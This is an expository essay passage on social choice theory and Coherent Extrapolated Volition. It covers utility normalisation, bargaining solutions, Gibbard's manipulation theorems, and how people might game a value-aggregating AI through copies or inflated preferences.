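Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, illustrate the difference between levels and gaps. We compare levels when we say that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and gaps when we say that the difference between them was greater than the difference an extra scoop of ice cream makes to a child.

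The weighted balance needs only comparable gaps, such as how much more Ana wants *x* than *y*. It doesn't depend on whether Ana is better off than Ben, so it is less demanding than many theories of justice, but it also ignores who is badly off. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both levels and gaps are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of facts about distribution.

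Comparisons do not have to be exact to be useful. Sen's example was the burning of Rome, which supposedly delighted Nero. We can say that the Romans together lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how his delight compares with any one Roman's suffering. Sen called this partial comparability. The same idea underlies letting each person's weight lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and acting only when every permitted set of weights gives the same result.

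### Why cardinal utilities alone do not help

Sen proved in 1970 that a rule cannot use the information that cardinal utilities add to rankings, such as Ana's 0.6 for *y*, without either comparing people or violating independence. The second row of the table is therefore no better than the first, which is surprising given the added information.

Suppose that in one profile Ana's utilities for *x* and *y* are 1 and 0.6, and in another they are 1 and 0. She prefers *x* in both. Multiplying the first pair by 2.5 and subtracting 1.5 gives the second. This changes only the zero and unit of her scale, so the rule must ignore it. Her utility for *z* may differ between the profiles, but under independence it can't affect how the rule ranks *x* and *y*. The rule must therefore treat Ana's utilities in the two profiles alike when it ranks *x* and *y*, and the same argument works for everyone else.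 The rule can therefore use only the order in which each person ranks *x* and *y*, so Arrow's theorem applies.

Cardinal information consists of ratios between gaps in a person's strength of preference. Ana's gap between *x* and *y* might be four tenths of her gap between *x* and *z*. This comparison requires the third outcome *z*, which independence doesn't allow a method to use when ranking *x* and *y*. A method that calculates a common scale from each person's own preferences, as several proposals do, must therefore violate independence to avoid a dictator.

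Samuelson had conjectured in 1967 that Arrow's result would survive if individuals and society both expressed their preferences as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved him right on one further condition. Their theorem carries Arrow's requirements over to cardinal preferences:

- Each person's utilities are meaningful only up to a choice of zero and unit, and the rule must return a group preference of the same kind.
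- The rule must handle every profile of such preferences, respect unanimity and have no dictator.
- By cardinal independence, the group's preference over any subset of the options depends only on people's cardinal preferences over that subset.
- By continuity, which is the added condition, slight changes in people's preferences never make the group's preference jump.

No rule meets all of these conditions, but Schmeidler and Kalai also showed that the impossibility fails without continuity. An AI that can only estimate people's volitions would have reason to keep continuity, because without it a tiny error in one estimate could completely change the AI's conclusion. Dropping continuity would also achieve little. If independence also covers subsets of two options, then by Sen's argument one person controls the group's ranking even without continuity, and only the sizes of the group's gaps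 between options remain open.

In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, Chichilnisky (1985) proved, without assuming independence, that no continuous rule for a finite number of options both treats everyone alike and respects unanimity. Adding up rescaled utilities, for example, fails to be continuous when two people have exactly opposite preferences. Their preferences cancel out and the group is indifferent, but the slightest change in either person's preferences gives the group a definite preference. Because the group's utility scale has no fixed unit, that preference is no weaker than any other.

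This may be a fault in the definition of a jump rather than in the rule. Commenting on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), an anonymous LessWrong post, Qiaochu Yuan made a similar complaint about Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem, pointing out that it relies on a notion of closeness that isolates complete indifference from every other preference. Instability in the coherence step is also least worrying near a tie, because an AI that requires a margin does nothing there. Independence is a more serious obstacle to the coherence step than this instability.

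### Imagining oneself as someone else

Harsanyi hoped to find a common scale in people's own judgements. Besides preferring *x* to *y*, Ana may have preferences about whose position she would occupy. She might rather be Ben under *y* than Chloe under *x*, with Ben's or Chloe's tastes and circumstances instead of her own. Philosophers call these extended preferences. If they satisfy the expected-utility axioms, a single function *U* describes them, and it covers every combination of an outcome and a person. We can then compare

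*U*(*x*, Ana) − *U*(*y*, Ana) with *U*(*y*, Ben) − *U*(*x*, Ben),

because both differences are in the same unit.

But this gives only one person's comparison, and Chloe's function may give a different one. Harsanyi thought everyone's extended preferences would be the same. People differ in their tastes because of their biology and upbringing, so he proposed to include these causes in the description of each position. Everyone would then judge the same fully described lives by the same psychological laws. John Broome objected in 1993 that a cause of a preference is not an object of it. Ana may understand why Ben's upbringing made him love solitude and still not want a solitary life, even one lived with Ben's upbringing.

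If people's extended preferences differ, we need a way to combine them. Matthew Adler proposed that one position is at least as good as another only if it ranks at least as high in everyone's extended preferences. Greaves and Lederman reply that this leaves almost nothing comparable. If even one person has a rational and fully informed preference for lives with less education, a life with more education is no longer better than an otherwise equal life with less. The same goes for health, pleasure and achievement. They think that in any medium-sized country, at least two people would disagree about almost every pair of positions.

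Greaves and Lederman then prove that rules meeting weaker conditions have the same fault. Their theorem allows the group ranking to be incomplete, and it requires only strict preference to carry over from one pair to the next. It also does not need every profile to be possible, as long as people could rank any four positions within some large set in any way. If the rule satisfies independence, respects unanimity and treats everyone alike, it is what they call "spineless", meaning that every person has a veto over every comparison in that set.

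This is close to what Gibbard and Weymark found for ordinary preferences. The designers wanted a common scale to escape Arrow's theorem, but if they build it from people's extended preferences, they face a related theorem. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up independence here as well. The designers therefore still face that choice, though extended preferences are a better basis for the comparison than facts about how each person gambles.

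### Equal ranges

The simplest way to set a scale is the one that the running example already uses. It gives each person's worst outcome the value 0 and their best outcome the value 1:

*v*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the lowest and highest utilities that person *i* gives to any outcome. The group then maximises the sum of the *v*ᵢ. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. The idea is as old as Arrow's theorem: according to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow himself mentioned it in 1951 and credited it to Abraham Kaplan.

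Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, give the most direct argument for relative utilitarianism. They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by a change in probability. If Ana values moving from lottery *y* to lottery *x* as much as raising her chance of getting her best outcome rather than her worst from 60% to 100%, the strength of her preference is 0.4. They then add an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's axioms. If two people disagree about a pair of lotteries, their preferences are equally strong by this measure, and everyone else is indifferent, then the group must be indifferent too.

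The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that the group maximises a weighted sum of the normalised utilities. In the case just described, one person gains *d* and the other loses *d*, so the group can be indifferent only if the two people's weights are equal. If every person cares about something that leaves everyone else indifferent, one can construct such a case for any two people, so all the weights must be equal.

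The running example has too few outcomes to meet that last condition. Whenever two of the three people disagree about a pair of lotteries and the third is indifferent, the two opposing preferences differ in strength, so the axiom never applies. The condition would also fail for humanity if extrapolation gave even two people identical wishes.

Karni and Weymark describe their measure as a normative judgement and do not claim to have discovered how strong people's preferences really are. They accept that it treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if that is false. Suppose that the worst outcome under consideration is a painful death for Ana and a dull afternoon for Chloe. Replacing Chloe's dull afternoon with her best outcome then counts as much as replacing Ana's painful death with hers.

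The scale also depends on which outcomes we include. Let *w* now stand for a new outcome, to which Ana and Chloe give 0.3 while Ben hates it and gives it −4. Ben's utilities now run from −4 to 1, so we add 4 to each and divide by 5:

| | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Ben, rescaled | 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.84 | 0.6 |

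Adding *w* changes the order from *y*, *x*, *z* to *x*, *z*, *y*, *w*. Ben loses most of his influence over the order of the original three outcomes because he strongly dislikes *w*, which nobody wanted to choose.

Yudkowsky has defended violations of independence of roughly this kind. In the comments under *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, he imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money to spend on influencing the decision. People might have to pay to prevent outcomes as well as to bring them about. If an outcome is no longer an option, those who would have paid to prevent it can spend that money on other things. He therefore thought that removing an outcome should sometimes affect the result, even though the group would not have chosen that outcome.

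This is a good argument for some violations, but it does not justify what happened to Ben. Without him, Ana and Chloe's combined utilities are 1.5 for *x*, 0.6 for *y*, 1 for *z* and 0.6 for *w*. They would have chosen *x* anyway, so in a sensible auction Ben would not need to pay anything to prevent *w*. Range normalisation still reduces his influence over the other options, as if *w* had been likely to win.

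### Which outcomes set the scale

The designers could limit this effect by rescaling utilities separately for each decision, using only the outcomes then available. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) proves that every method of this general type can then produce cycles.

In the running example, when only *x* and *y* are available, each person's better option has value 1 and their worse option has value 0, so adding up the values is the same as counting votes. Rescaling for each decision thus turns a rule that weighs strength of preference into majority voting whenever there are two options, and the pairwise choices again form Condorcet's cycle.

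Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore prefer to set the scale once, across all the decisions that might arise. For CEV, this would mean using a very wide range of possible futures. Nearly everyone's worst outcome would be some extreme horror, and ordinary disagreements would shrink to a tiny part of each person's scale. If they shrank by the same proportion for everyone, no one would lose influence relative to others. But people who can imagine, or care about, more extreme horrors than others would lose influence over everything else.

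Sen's more basic objection to giving the worst outcome 0 and the best 1 was that other scales look just as fair. For example, one could give the worst outcome 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1, which fixes the distance between a person's worst outcome and their average. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets this distance as the amount someone would pay to have the outcome chosen at random rather than by their nemesis. Andrew Sepielli, writing about how to compare moral theories, asked why one should not fix the distance between the average and the best outcome instead.

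Applying the same formula to everyone does not determine which formula to use, and in the running example the choice changes the winner. Sen's alternative gives totals of about 0.96 for *x*, 1.21 for *y* and 0.83 for *z*, so *y* still wins. If we instead fix the distance between the average and the best outcome, Ana's and Chloe's support for *x* over *y* adds up to 1.86 and Ben's opposition to 1.67, so *x* wins.

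### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think that one formula is better than the rest. They make the variance of everyone's utilities equal, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

*v*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − meanᵢ) / σᵢ,

with σᵢ the standard deviation, or the square root of the variance. Their main interest is in a person who is unsure which moral theory is true and wants to compare how much is at stake according to each, but they believe their arguments also bear on comparisons between people.

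Equalising the variance is meant to give everyone an equal say overall. Suppose there are a hundred possible outcomes. Paula likes half of them and dislikes the other half, while Quentin objects to just one and is indifferent among the rest. Paula prefers one outcome to the other in about half of all possible pairs, and Quentin in only about 2% of them. If both their scales run from 0 to 1, Paula therefore has far more influence over decisions in general. Equalising the variance compensates by giving Quentin's one objection about five times the weight of any of Paula's preferences.

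Cotton-Barratt and colleagues formalise the idea of an equal say in two ways. Each leads to more than one method, depending on the further assumptions, but only variance normalisation follows from both, in each case under the assumptions they consider most natural. They call their conclusion tentative, which seems right, because someone who prefers another method can reject either those assumptions or the idea that fairness requires an equal say. One reason to reject an equal say is that some people may care less than others about how the future goes. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* also finds no way to interpret variance in terms of what a person would pay, because variance depends on squared utilities.

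The greatest difficulty is that variance depends on the number of outcomes or their probabilities. If *x*, *y* and *z* are equally likely, variance normalisation ranks them in the same order as before, with *y* first. If we add *w* and treat all four as equally likely, *x* wins, as it did under range normalisation. If *w* has a probability of only 1% and the others share the rest equally, *x* still wins, but at 0.1%, *y* wins again. Variance normalisation has the advantage of being less sensitive than range normalisation to remote possibilities, but the AI needs an exact probability for *w* to calculate how much weight to give Ben's preferences about the other three outcomes.

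For CEV, it is unclear what these probabilities should describe. They cannot be the chances that the AI will bring about each outcome, because those chances depend on the scale. Giving every outcome the same probability does not help either, since the designers could divide *w* into a hundred slightly different versions, and each would add to the variance of Ben's utilities.

### Bargaining instead of a scale

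John Nash found a way to combine utilities in 1950 that does not need anyone to choose a scale. He considered people who can agree on any of several outcomes, or on a lottery among them, and who fall back on some default if they do not agree. Economists call the default the disagreement point. If *d*ᵢ is person *i*'s utility at that point, the Nash bargaining solution is the outcome or lottery that maximises

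(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

with nobody left worse off than at the disagreement point. If we double all of Ben's utilities, we double every possible value of the product, so the same choice still comes out on top. Adding a constant to his utilities makes no difference, because it cancels out in the subtraction.

Nash showed that his bargaining solution is the only one with four properties. It does not depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility scale, leaves no improvement that everyone would accept, treats people alike when their situations are alike, and does not change if we remove unchosen options and keep the disagreement point fixed. The last property resembles Arrow's independence condition, but it concerns removing options while people's preferences stay the same.

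Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each consider the default exactly as bad as their worst outcome among *x*, *y* and *z*. The Nash solution is then a lottery with a 31% chance of *x*, a 46% chance of *y* and a 23% chance of *z*. It gives Ana an expected utility of 0.59, Ben 0.50 and Chloe 0.38.

A weighted sum can describe this choice only after it has been made. The weights that fit are 30, 35 and 46, but they give every lottery the same score, so the weights alone would not have picked this one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classes methods like Nash's as "collective normalisations", because each person's scale depends on everyone else's utilities. If we instead scale everyone's utilities to have the same range or the same variance, we can work out Ana's scale without knowing anything about Ben.

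The result now depends on the disagreement point, as it depended on the common scale before. Suppose the default is worse for Ana than we assumed, as far below her worst outcome as her best outcome is above it. Nothing changes for Ben and Chloe. The Nash solution then drops *x* altogether and gives *y* a 46% chance and *z* a 54% chance, which reduces Ana's expected utility from 0.59 to 0.28. She gets less because she has more to lose if there is no agreement. This is a realistic description of her weak position in a negotiation, but it is hard to defend as a rule for an AI that is supposed to count everyone equally. It also rewards anyone who can make the default worse for other people. Cederborg's objection to starting from a randomly chosen dictator concerns an extreme case of this problem.

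If the default is one of the three outcomes, bargaining leaves that outcome in place, because no lottery over the three helps one of these people without harming another.

The Nash solution also violates Harsanyi's axioms. In Diamond's example of the single dose of medicine, the product is 0 if either Ana or Ben is certain to get the dose, and 0.25 if they toss a coin for it. Nash's method chooses the coin toss, as Diamond wanted. But after Ana wins the toss, giving her the dose still has a product of 0, and tossing again still has a product of 0.25. An AI using this method would keep tossing the coin unless it committed to the first result.

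Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different solution in 1975, which gives each person the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. With the original default, Ana, Ben and Chloe get about 0.48 each. Like Nash's solution, it avoids choosing a scale, and it depends just as much on the disagreement point.

### Facts or ethical judgements

The variety of scales supports a suspicion Lionel Robbins expressed in the 1930s. He told a story about a Brahmin who heard the utilitarian view that everyone's happiness counts equally, and replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathise with the Brahmin, but could not think of an observation that would prove him wrong. In a passage from 1938 that Karni and Weymark quote, he concluded that the assumption of equal capacities must rest "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

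Robbins's claim that observation cannot establish comparisons between people is weaker than Arrow's claim that such comparisons have no meaning. We often judge that one person is suffering more than another, such as a bereaved friend compared with one who has missed a train, and few people think these judgements are meaningless. But they are reliable only when the difference is large, and in the running example an error of 10% in Ben's scale is enough to change the winner.

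Daniel Hausman accepted in 1995 that strength of preference can be compared between people, but thought there was only one way to do it. He argued that if well-being consists in getting what you want, the natural comparison is how near each person is to the top of their own scale. This leads to a rule that scores everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. He found its results unacceptable as a measure of well-being and concluded that well-being must be something other than satisfied preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject his claim that there is only one method, because several others put people's preferences on a common scale.

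Hausman's conclusion would not refute CEV, because the coherence step compares how strongly people want things and need not assume that they are better off when they get them. But if the numbers don't measure well-being, the designers need some other reason to count a stronger preference for more. Yudkowsky's reason seems to be that a wish is more a person's own if it has strong emotion or settled philosophy behind it. That may be a good reason to act on the wish, but it doesn't give the designers a way to compare Ana's emotion with Chloe's philosophy.

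In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome held, roughly, that saying Ana's gain is as large as Ben's loss already means that the two balance in deciding what is better overall. He denied that we first measure how good something is for each person and then decide how much each amount should count. On his view, comparing people is therefore part of ethics. Karni and Weymark agree to the extent that they treat their own measure as a normative judgement, although they could accept that there are other facts about how well off people are.

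If Broome is right, a design that leaves even inalienable rights for the extrapolated volitions to decide has a problem. The AI needs a formula for comparing strengths of preference before it can combine those volitions, and the formula is itself an ethical judgement. It is easier to overlook than a list of rights because it looks like a technical detail.

### Whether extrapolation supplies a unit

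Extrapolation improves the preferences that go into the sum. Ana may learn that *z* is not as bad as she thought, or that *y* would bore her, which changes the position of her middle outcome in the table or reverses the order. But her utilities still describe only how she would choose among lotteries. Even if the AI knew those choices perfectly, it could not work out from them how many of her units equal one of Ben's. Doubling the utilities of a perfectly informed person, however fast she thinks, still represents the same preferences.

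Extrapolation could still help in a few ways. Yudkowsky's measure of strength does not depend on lotteries, and an AI that could read people's brains in detail might compare their emotions directly. Some later writers on CEV have hoped to find a unit in the activity of neurons. CEV also extrapolates people as if they had "grown up farther together", which might make their extended preferences more alike. Greaves and Lederman assume only that idealised preferences are consistent and well informed, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. People who also argued with and came to understand one another could disagree less, though Broome's objection to Harsanyi suggests that they could understand each other's tastes without sharing them.

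In 2013, Yudkowsky considered a different kind of unit in the comments under *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*. He wrote that he would not want to trade whole stars turned into paperclips against individual small sentient beings on equal terms, even if he gained overall, and suggested that the scale might depend on how much matter a trade affects. This replaces a comparison of minds with a physical quantity that an AI could measure. It may be reasonable for dividing resources between agents that have little in common, but it seems unsuitable for many human disagreements. For example, the survival of an old language may be enormously important to its speakers, but it involves hardly any physical material.

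The AI could also use people's extrapolated volitions to decide how to compare their utilities, but the volitions may disagree, and averaging their answers can produce a contradiction. Suppose Ana thinks one unit of Chloe's utility is worth two of her own, and Chloe thinks it is worth half of one of Ana's. The average of 2 and ½ is 1.25, so one of Chloe's units appears to be worth 1.25 of Ana's. But if we express the same opinions as the worth of Ana's unit in Chloe's units, the ratios are ½ and 2, and one of Ana's units appears to be worth 1.25 of Chloe's. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root avoids the contradiction and makes the units equal, but that method doesn't come from the extrapolated volitions either.

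## 1973 to 1978: Gibbard's theorems on manipulation

If a rule for combining preferences relies on people to report them, people may gain by lying. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each report utilities between 0 and 1, and the AI adds them up. If everyone is honest, *y* wins with 1.6, although it is Chloe's worst outcome. If she reports her utility for *x* as 1 instead of 0.5, the total for *x* rises from 1.5 to 2 and *x* wins, which gives her a utility of 0.5 instead of 0. The upper limit of 1 only prevents her from exaggerating enough to get *z*.

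Ana and Ben can exaggerate too. If all three report 1 for their middle outcome, every outcome totals 2, and the AI learns only which outcome each person likes least.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973) proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* that hardly any rule avoids this problem. A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a strategy-proof rule chooses a single outcome from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three outcomes are possible, the rule has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes. The economist Mark Satterthwaite found this result independently and published it in 1975.

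One can derive this from Arrow's theorem. Assume for simplicity that nobody is indifferent between any outcomes. Suppose that the rule chooses *x*, and one person then changes their ranking but keeps everything that was below *x* below it. A strategy-proof rule must still choose *x*. If it switched to another outcome *w*, there would be two possibilities:

- The person ranked *w* above *x* before the change. They could then have obtained *w* by falsely reporting the new ranking.
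- The person ranked *w* below *x* before the change, and so still does. They can now get *x* back by falsely reporting the old ranking.

We can use this fact to build a group ranking. To compare *x* and *y*, we move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keep each person's order between them, and rank higher whichever one the rule chooses. The choice can't depend on how people rank anything else, so the group ranking satisfies Arrow's independence condition. Similar arguments show that it respects unanimity and contains no cycles. By Arrow's theorem, the group ranking therefore has a dictator. The rule always chooses the outcome at the top of the group ranking, so it always chooses the dictator's favourite.

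Critics of Arrow asked why a group's verdicts on different profiles should be consistent with one another. Manipulation gives a clear reason to compare two profiles, because one contains Chloe's true preferences and the other contains what she might report instead.

Gibbard's theorem applies to any procedure in which each person chooses from a set of actions and the actions together determine the outcome, which he called a game form. An action is dominant for someone if it serves them at least as well as any alternative, whatever everyone else does. If everyone has a dominant action whatever their preferences, the game form either has a dictator or allows at most two outcomes. The actions can be submitting rankings, reporting utilities, or bidding in the auction that Yudkowsky imagined. If the money in that auction has no other use, some bidders will do better by guessing what others will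 bid than by following any fixed plan.

The exception for two outcomes applies to the coherence rule if the AI asks only whether to prevent some specific thing, and acts if 95% of people say yes. Nobody can then gain by answering falsely. But with three outcomes, even a unanimity rule can be manipulated. Suppose two people both prefer *x* and *y* to the default, but one likes *x* best and the other likes *y* best. The AI considers *x* first and takes the first option that both prefer to the default. If they are honest, it chooses *x*. The person who likes *y* best can get *y* by claiming that *x* is worse than the default.

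The AI might also leave a question open instead of choosing an outcome. Gibbard argued that we can't tell whether a rule with ties is open to manipulation until we know how the ties will be broken. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, generalised the theorem to rules that allow ties, without assuming that people share beliefs about how the ties will be broken. Their version is closer to CEV, because people may well disagree about what humanity would do with a choice the AI left to it.

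### Rules that use chance

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered rules that turn people's rankings into a lottery over the outcomes. Such a rule is strategy-proof if no lie can ever raise anyone's expected utility. He gave examples that he himself called unattractive:

- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and choose the outcome at the top of it.
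- Put the names of the outcomes in a hat, draw two, and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

His theorem shows that every strategy-proof rule is a random mixture of rules that are each either unilateral or duple. In a unilateral rule, only one person's ballot has any effect. A duple rule allows only two outcomes, which are fixed before anyone votes.

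Part of the reason is that a strategy-proof rule severely limits how a ballot can affect the lottery. Suppose swapping Ana's second and third choices on her ballot changes the probability of her first choice. If she cares about her first choice far more than anything else, she gains by submitting whichever ballot makes it more likely, even if that ballot is false. So a strategy-proof rule cannot let the swap affect that probability. In general, swapping two neighbouring outcomes on a ballot may change only the probabilities of those two.

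Mixtures that include a duple rule can override unanimous preferences, because the random draw may limit the vote to two disastrous outcomes. Gibbard therefore also required that an outcome have no chance of winning if everyone prefers another outcome. With at least three outcomes, the only strategy-proof rules left are random dictatorships, in which each person has a fixed probability of being the one whose favourite wins. If everyone must have the same probability, the only such rule is to draw one ballot at random and choose the favourite on it.

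The theorem assumes that nobody is indifferent between outcomes. Gibbard showed that indifference allows other strategy-proof rules, such as one where a "prime henchman" chooses among the outcomes that the dictator likes equally. But whenever nobody is indifferent, these rules must still give the same results as one of Gibbard's mixtures.

Random dictatorship treats people alike and gives them no reason to lie, but it ignores agreement on anything but first choices. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005), in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*, imagine a thousand people who each have a different favourite but share a second choice. Random dictatorship never chooses it, even if everyone likes it almost as much as their favourite and everything else far less. Gibbard proved that if a strategy-proof rule never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer another lottery, it must have an ordinary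 dictator.

This makes random dictatorship a poor replacement for the coherence step, which is supposed to find what people have in common. Random dictatorship also offers no protection against malicious wishes. In Cederborg's example, the 1% who wish to create a hell for everyone else would have a 1% chance of getting it, however strongly the other 99% objected.

### Why reporting strength of preference does not help

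A rule that uses information about how much people like a compromise might seem able to choose it without rewarding lies. Suppose Ana most wants *x* and Ben most wants *z*. Each rates their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0, and a compromise *c* somewhere in between. The AI chooses *c* if both rate it above 0.5, and otherwise tosses a coin between *x* and *z*. The toss is worth 0.5 to each of them, so each prefers *c* to the toss only if they rate *c* above 0.5, and neither can gain by lying about *c*.

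Ben can gain by lying if *c* is actually Ana's favourite. If he honestly rates it at 0.6, the AI chooses it. If he claims to rate it at 0.4, the AI tosses a coin between *c* and *z*, which is worth 0.8 to him. The designers could prevent this by always tossing the coin when *c* is someone's favourite. But Ana could then claim to like *x* slightly more than *c*, and if Ben was honest, she would get *c* for certain.

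Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended his theorem on rules that use chance to game forms, where people may choose from any finite set of actions instead of submitting a ranking. In an unpublished 1980 paper, Aanund Hylland proved that random dictatorship remains the only possibility when people report utilities. Dutta and colleagues give a simpler proof. They assume that there are at least three outcomes, that each person has a unique favourite, and that the rule gives an outcome probability 1 if it is everyone's favourite. Under these assumptions, any strategy-proof rule must be a random dictatorship.

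They also find a small exception to the result. If people can't have arbitrarily small differences in utility between outcomes, other strategy-proof rules exist. But as the smallest possible difference shrinks to zero, the results of these rules approach random dictatorship wherever they converge. Another way to avoid the result is to weaken the definition of strategy-proofness. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) points out that the theorem for rankings depends crucially on this definition. For instance, we might count a lie as profitable only if it would help under every set of utilities that fits the person's true ranking. This definition permits lies that help under only some of those utilities.

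### An AI that collects no ballots

If Yudkowsky's AI had a complete readout of each person's brain state, it would see that Chloe's utility for *x* is 0.5, whatever she said. Misreporting in Gibbard's sense would be impossible, so his theorems would not restrict how the AI could combine what it read. The designers could use a sum of utilities, which would be risky in an election. They would also have less reason to accept Arrow's independence condition as a protection against dishonest voters.

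But the AI may first have to learn about people in more ordinary ways. In the comments under Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), one reader asked how the AI could safely scan everyone's brain before it had human values. Another suggested that it could start from the web, psychological research and conversations with people, and gradually improve its estimates. People could try to mislead it at that stage, and the theorems apply directly to any decision that depends on what they choose to tell it.

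Even a perfect readout reveals only the preferences people have when the AI reads them, and someone who knows the rule in advance might change their preferences before then.

### Changing oneself before the reading

Gibbard's theorem on game forms can cover this case if we treat the mind each person brings to the reading as their action. Suppose people could give themselves any preferences they liked, but judged the result by their original preferences. Under any rule that doesn't use chance, has at least three possible outcomes and has no dictator, leaving one's mind alone would not always be the best choice. This is an inference from the theorem, not something Gibbard discussed, and it depends on a fixed group of people with complete control over their preferences. If their control is more limited, the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could gain by changing their preferences, and the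 comparison with voting is only an analogy.

Some changes would have very little downside for the person making them. In a comment on lukeprog's *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2011), which suggests a unit of preference based on the activity of neurons, roystgnr asked what would happen if he multiplied his own utility function by 100. He would still make all the same decisions, but would have many more "votes" in any collective one. If Chloe did this and the AI added up the unadjusted numbers, *z* would win. She could not achieve that by lying on a scale from 0 to 1.

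Giving everyone's utilities the same range cancels such a multiplication, but it creates other incentives. Suppose again that Ben hates a fourth outcome, *w*, so much that his preferences among the other three count for little, and *x* wins. If he made himself dislike *w* only as much as *x*, the three people's original utilities for *x*, *y* and *z* would apply again. His favourite, *y*, would then win, and *w* would still have no chance. The rule would reward people for caring less about terrible outcomes that nobody intends to choose.

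Under Yudkowsky's own measures of strength and muddle, a movement might gain influence by encouraging passion and suppressing doubt among its members, without any technology for editing minds. A single person among billions would rarely gain much from this, but a large movement might, and so might someone who could increase the strength of their wishes without limit.

### Copies and like-minded people

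Wei Dai's post describes another kind of manipulation. In 2045, a villain called Dr. Evil learns that CEV will begin in a week and will give every human equal weight. He can scan his brain but has room to store only a few hundred scans. But identical copies compress very well, so he makes a trillion copies of himself. He then gives each a unique experience so that the AI will count them as separate people. The rest of humanity ends up with less than 1% of the weight.

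None of Gibbard's theorems covers this trick, because they all assume a fixed group of people. The trick works even against random dictatorship. If Chloe makes one copy of herself, two of the four ballots in the hat are for *z*, and the probability that *z* wins rises from a third to a half. If the rule adds up utilities instead, a copy has the same effect as doubling her numbers, so *z* wins.

Under a unanimity rule, a person gains no power by making copies of themselves, because one person can already veto any action. With a threshold of 95% and eight billion other people, about 421 million copies could block any action, and more than 150 billion could make the AI act against everyone else's wishes.

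Populations already grow at different rates, and copying is an extreme case of this. One commenter suggested counting only people alive at some earlier date, such as the year 2000, but asked why this would be fairer than using 1900. Every date favours the groups that had grown most by then. But an early date removes the incentive to create supporters later, which may matter more to the designers than finding a date that is fair to everyone.

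It does not necessarily remove the incentive to kill opponents. Readers raised this problem in comments on Wei Dai's post and on Alex Mennen's *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. If the AI counts only those still alive when it starts, killing people who disagree is as effective as creating people who agree. Counting everyone who was alive on an earlier date would remove this incentive only if the AI could still work out what the dead would have wanted.

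Another proposal was to count possible people as well as actual ones. Wei Dai replied that the AI would need a definition of a human mind that could pick out possible people. If the designers chose a typical mind as the standard, their choice would determine the result. If they took the average of existing minds, Dr. Evil could shift the average with his copies.

The AI could instead give less weight to people who resemble one another. A commenter called Blueberry suggested counting the first copy's wish as a tenth of the original's, the second copy's as a hundredth, and so on, so that the original and any number of copies would together have at most 10/9 of one person's weight. But if the same discount applied to everyone, a million people who independently wanted the same thing would also count for little more than one. Another commenter, Tiiba, pointed out that under a similar idea, a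 fringe group would have only slightly less influence than a major political party.

This objection is especially serious for CEV, because the coherence step is supposed to act on widespread agreement. To discount copies without discounting agreement, the AI would have to consider how people came to agree. That isn't simple either, since people extrapolated as if they had grown up together would not reach agreement independently.

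Scott Alexander proposed that the AI commit to destroying the copies of anyone who tried this, because the threat would deter people and so increase total utility. Wei Dai asked whose utility he meant. Once Dr. Evil has 99% of the weight, an AI that maximises the total has no reason to punish him, and Alexander withdrew the argument. The threat would work only if the designers built it in before anyone made copies, but then the designers would be deciding who counts, instead of the extrapolated volitions.

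### Whether extrapolation would undo the change

Extrapolation might remove some of these advantages. One of Wei Dai's readers thought that Dr. Evil, being human, might regret the scheme once he knew more and had thought longer. Another, Baughn, replied that it would be safer to assume he would still be evil. A third, dclayh, pointed out that the copies might frustrate one another, because each would want to rule the others. That would help only if each wanted power for himself. If they didn't care which of them ruled the world, or simply wanted to destroy it, their wishes would agree.

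Multiplying one's own utilities is harder to undo, because it can be done without making a mistake. Fred would be horrified to look back on his plan to murder Steve, but someone who deliberately makes their wishes stronger may know what they are doing and never regret it. Extrapolating people as if they "were more the people we wished we were" could preserve the change, since it made them what they wished to be. The commenter blogospheroid thought such phrases would make Dr. Evil's scheme extremely powerful. He hoped that the AI's caution would lead it to report something strange to the programmers before acting.

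The AI could also extrapolate each person from their state before the change. It would need records of that earlier state and a way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary growth. Someone who adopts a religion, falls in love or has children may also come to care about some things far more than before, and many people would want those changes to count.

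## 1979 onward: people who differ in beliefs as well as wishes

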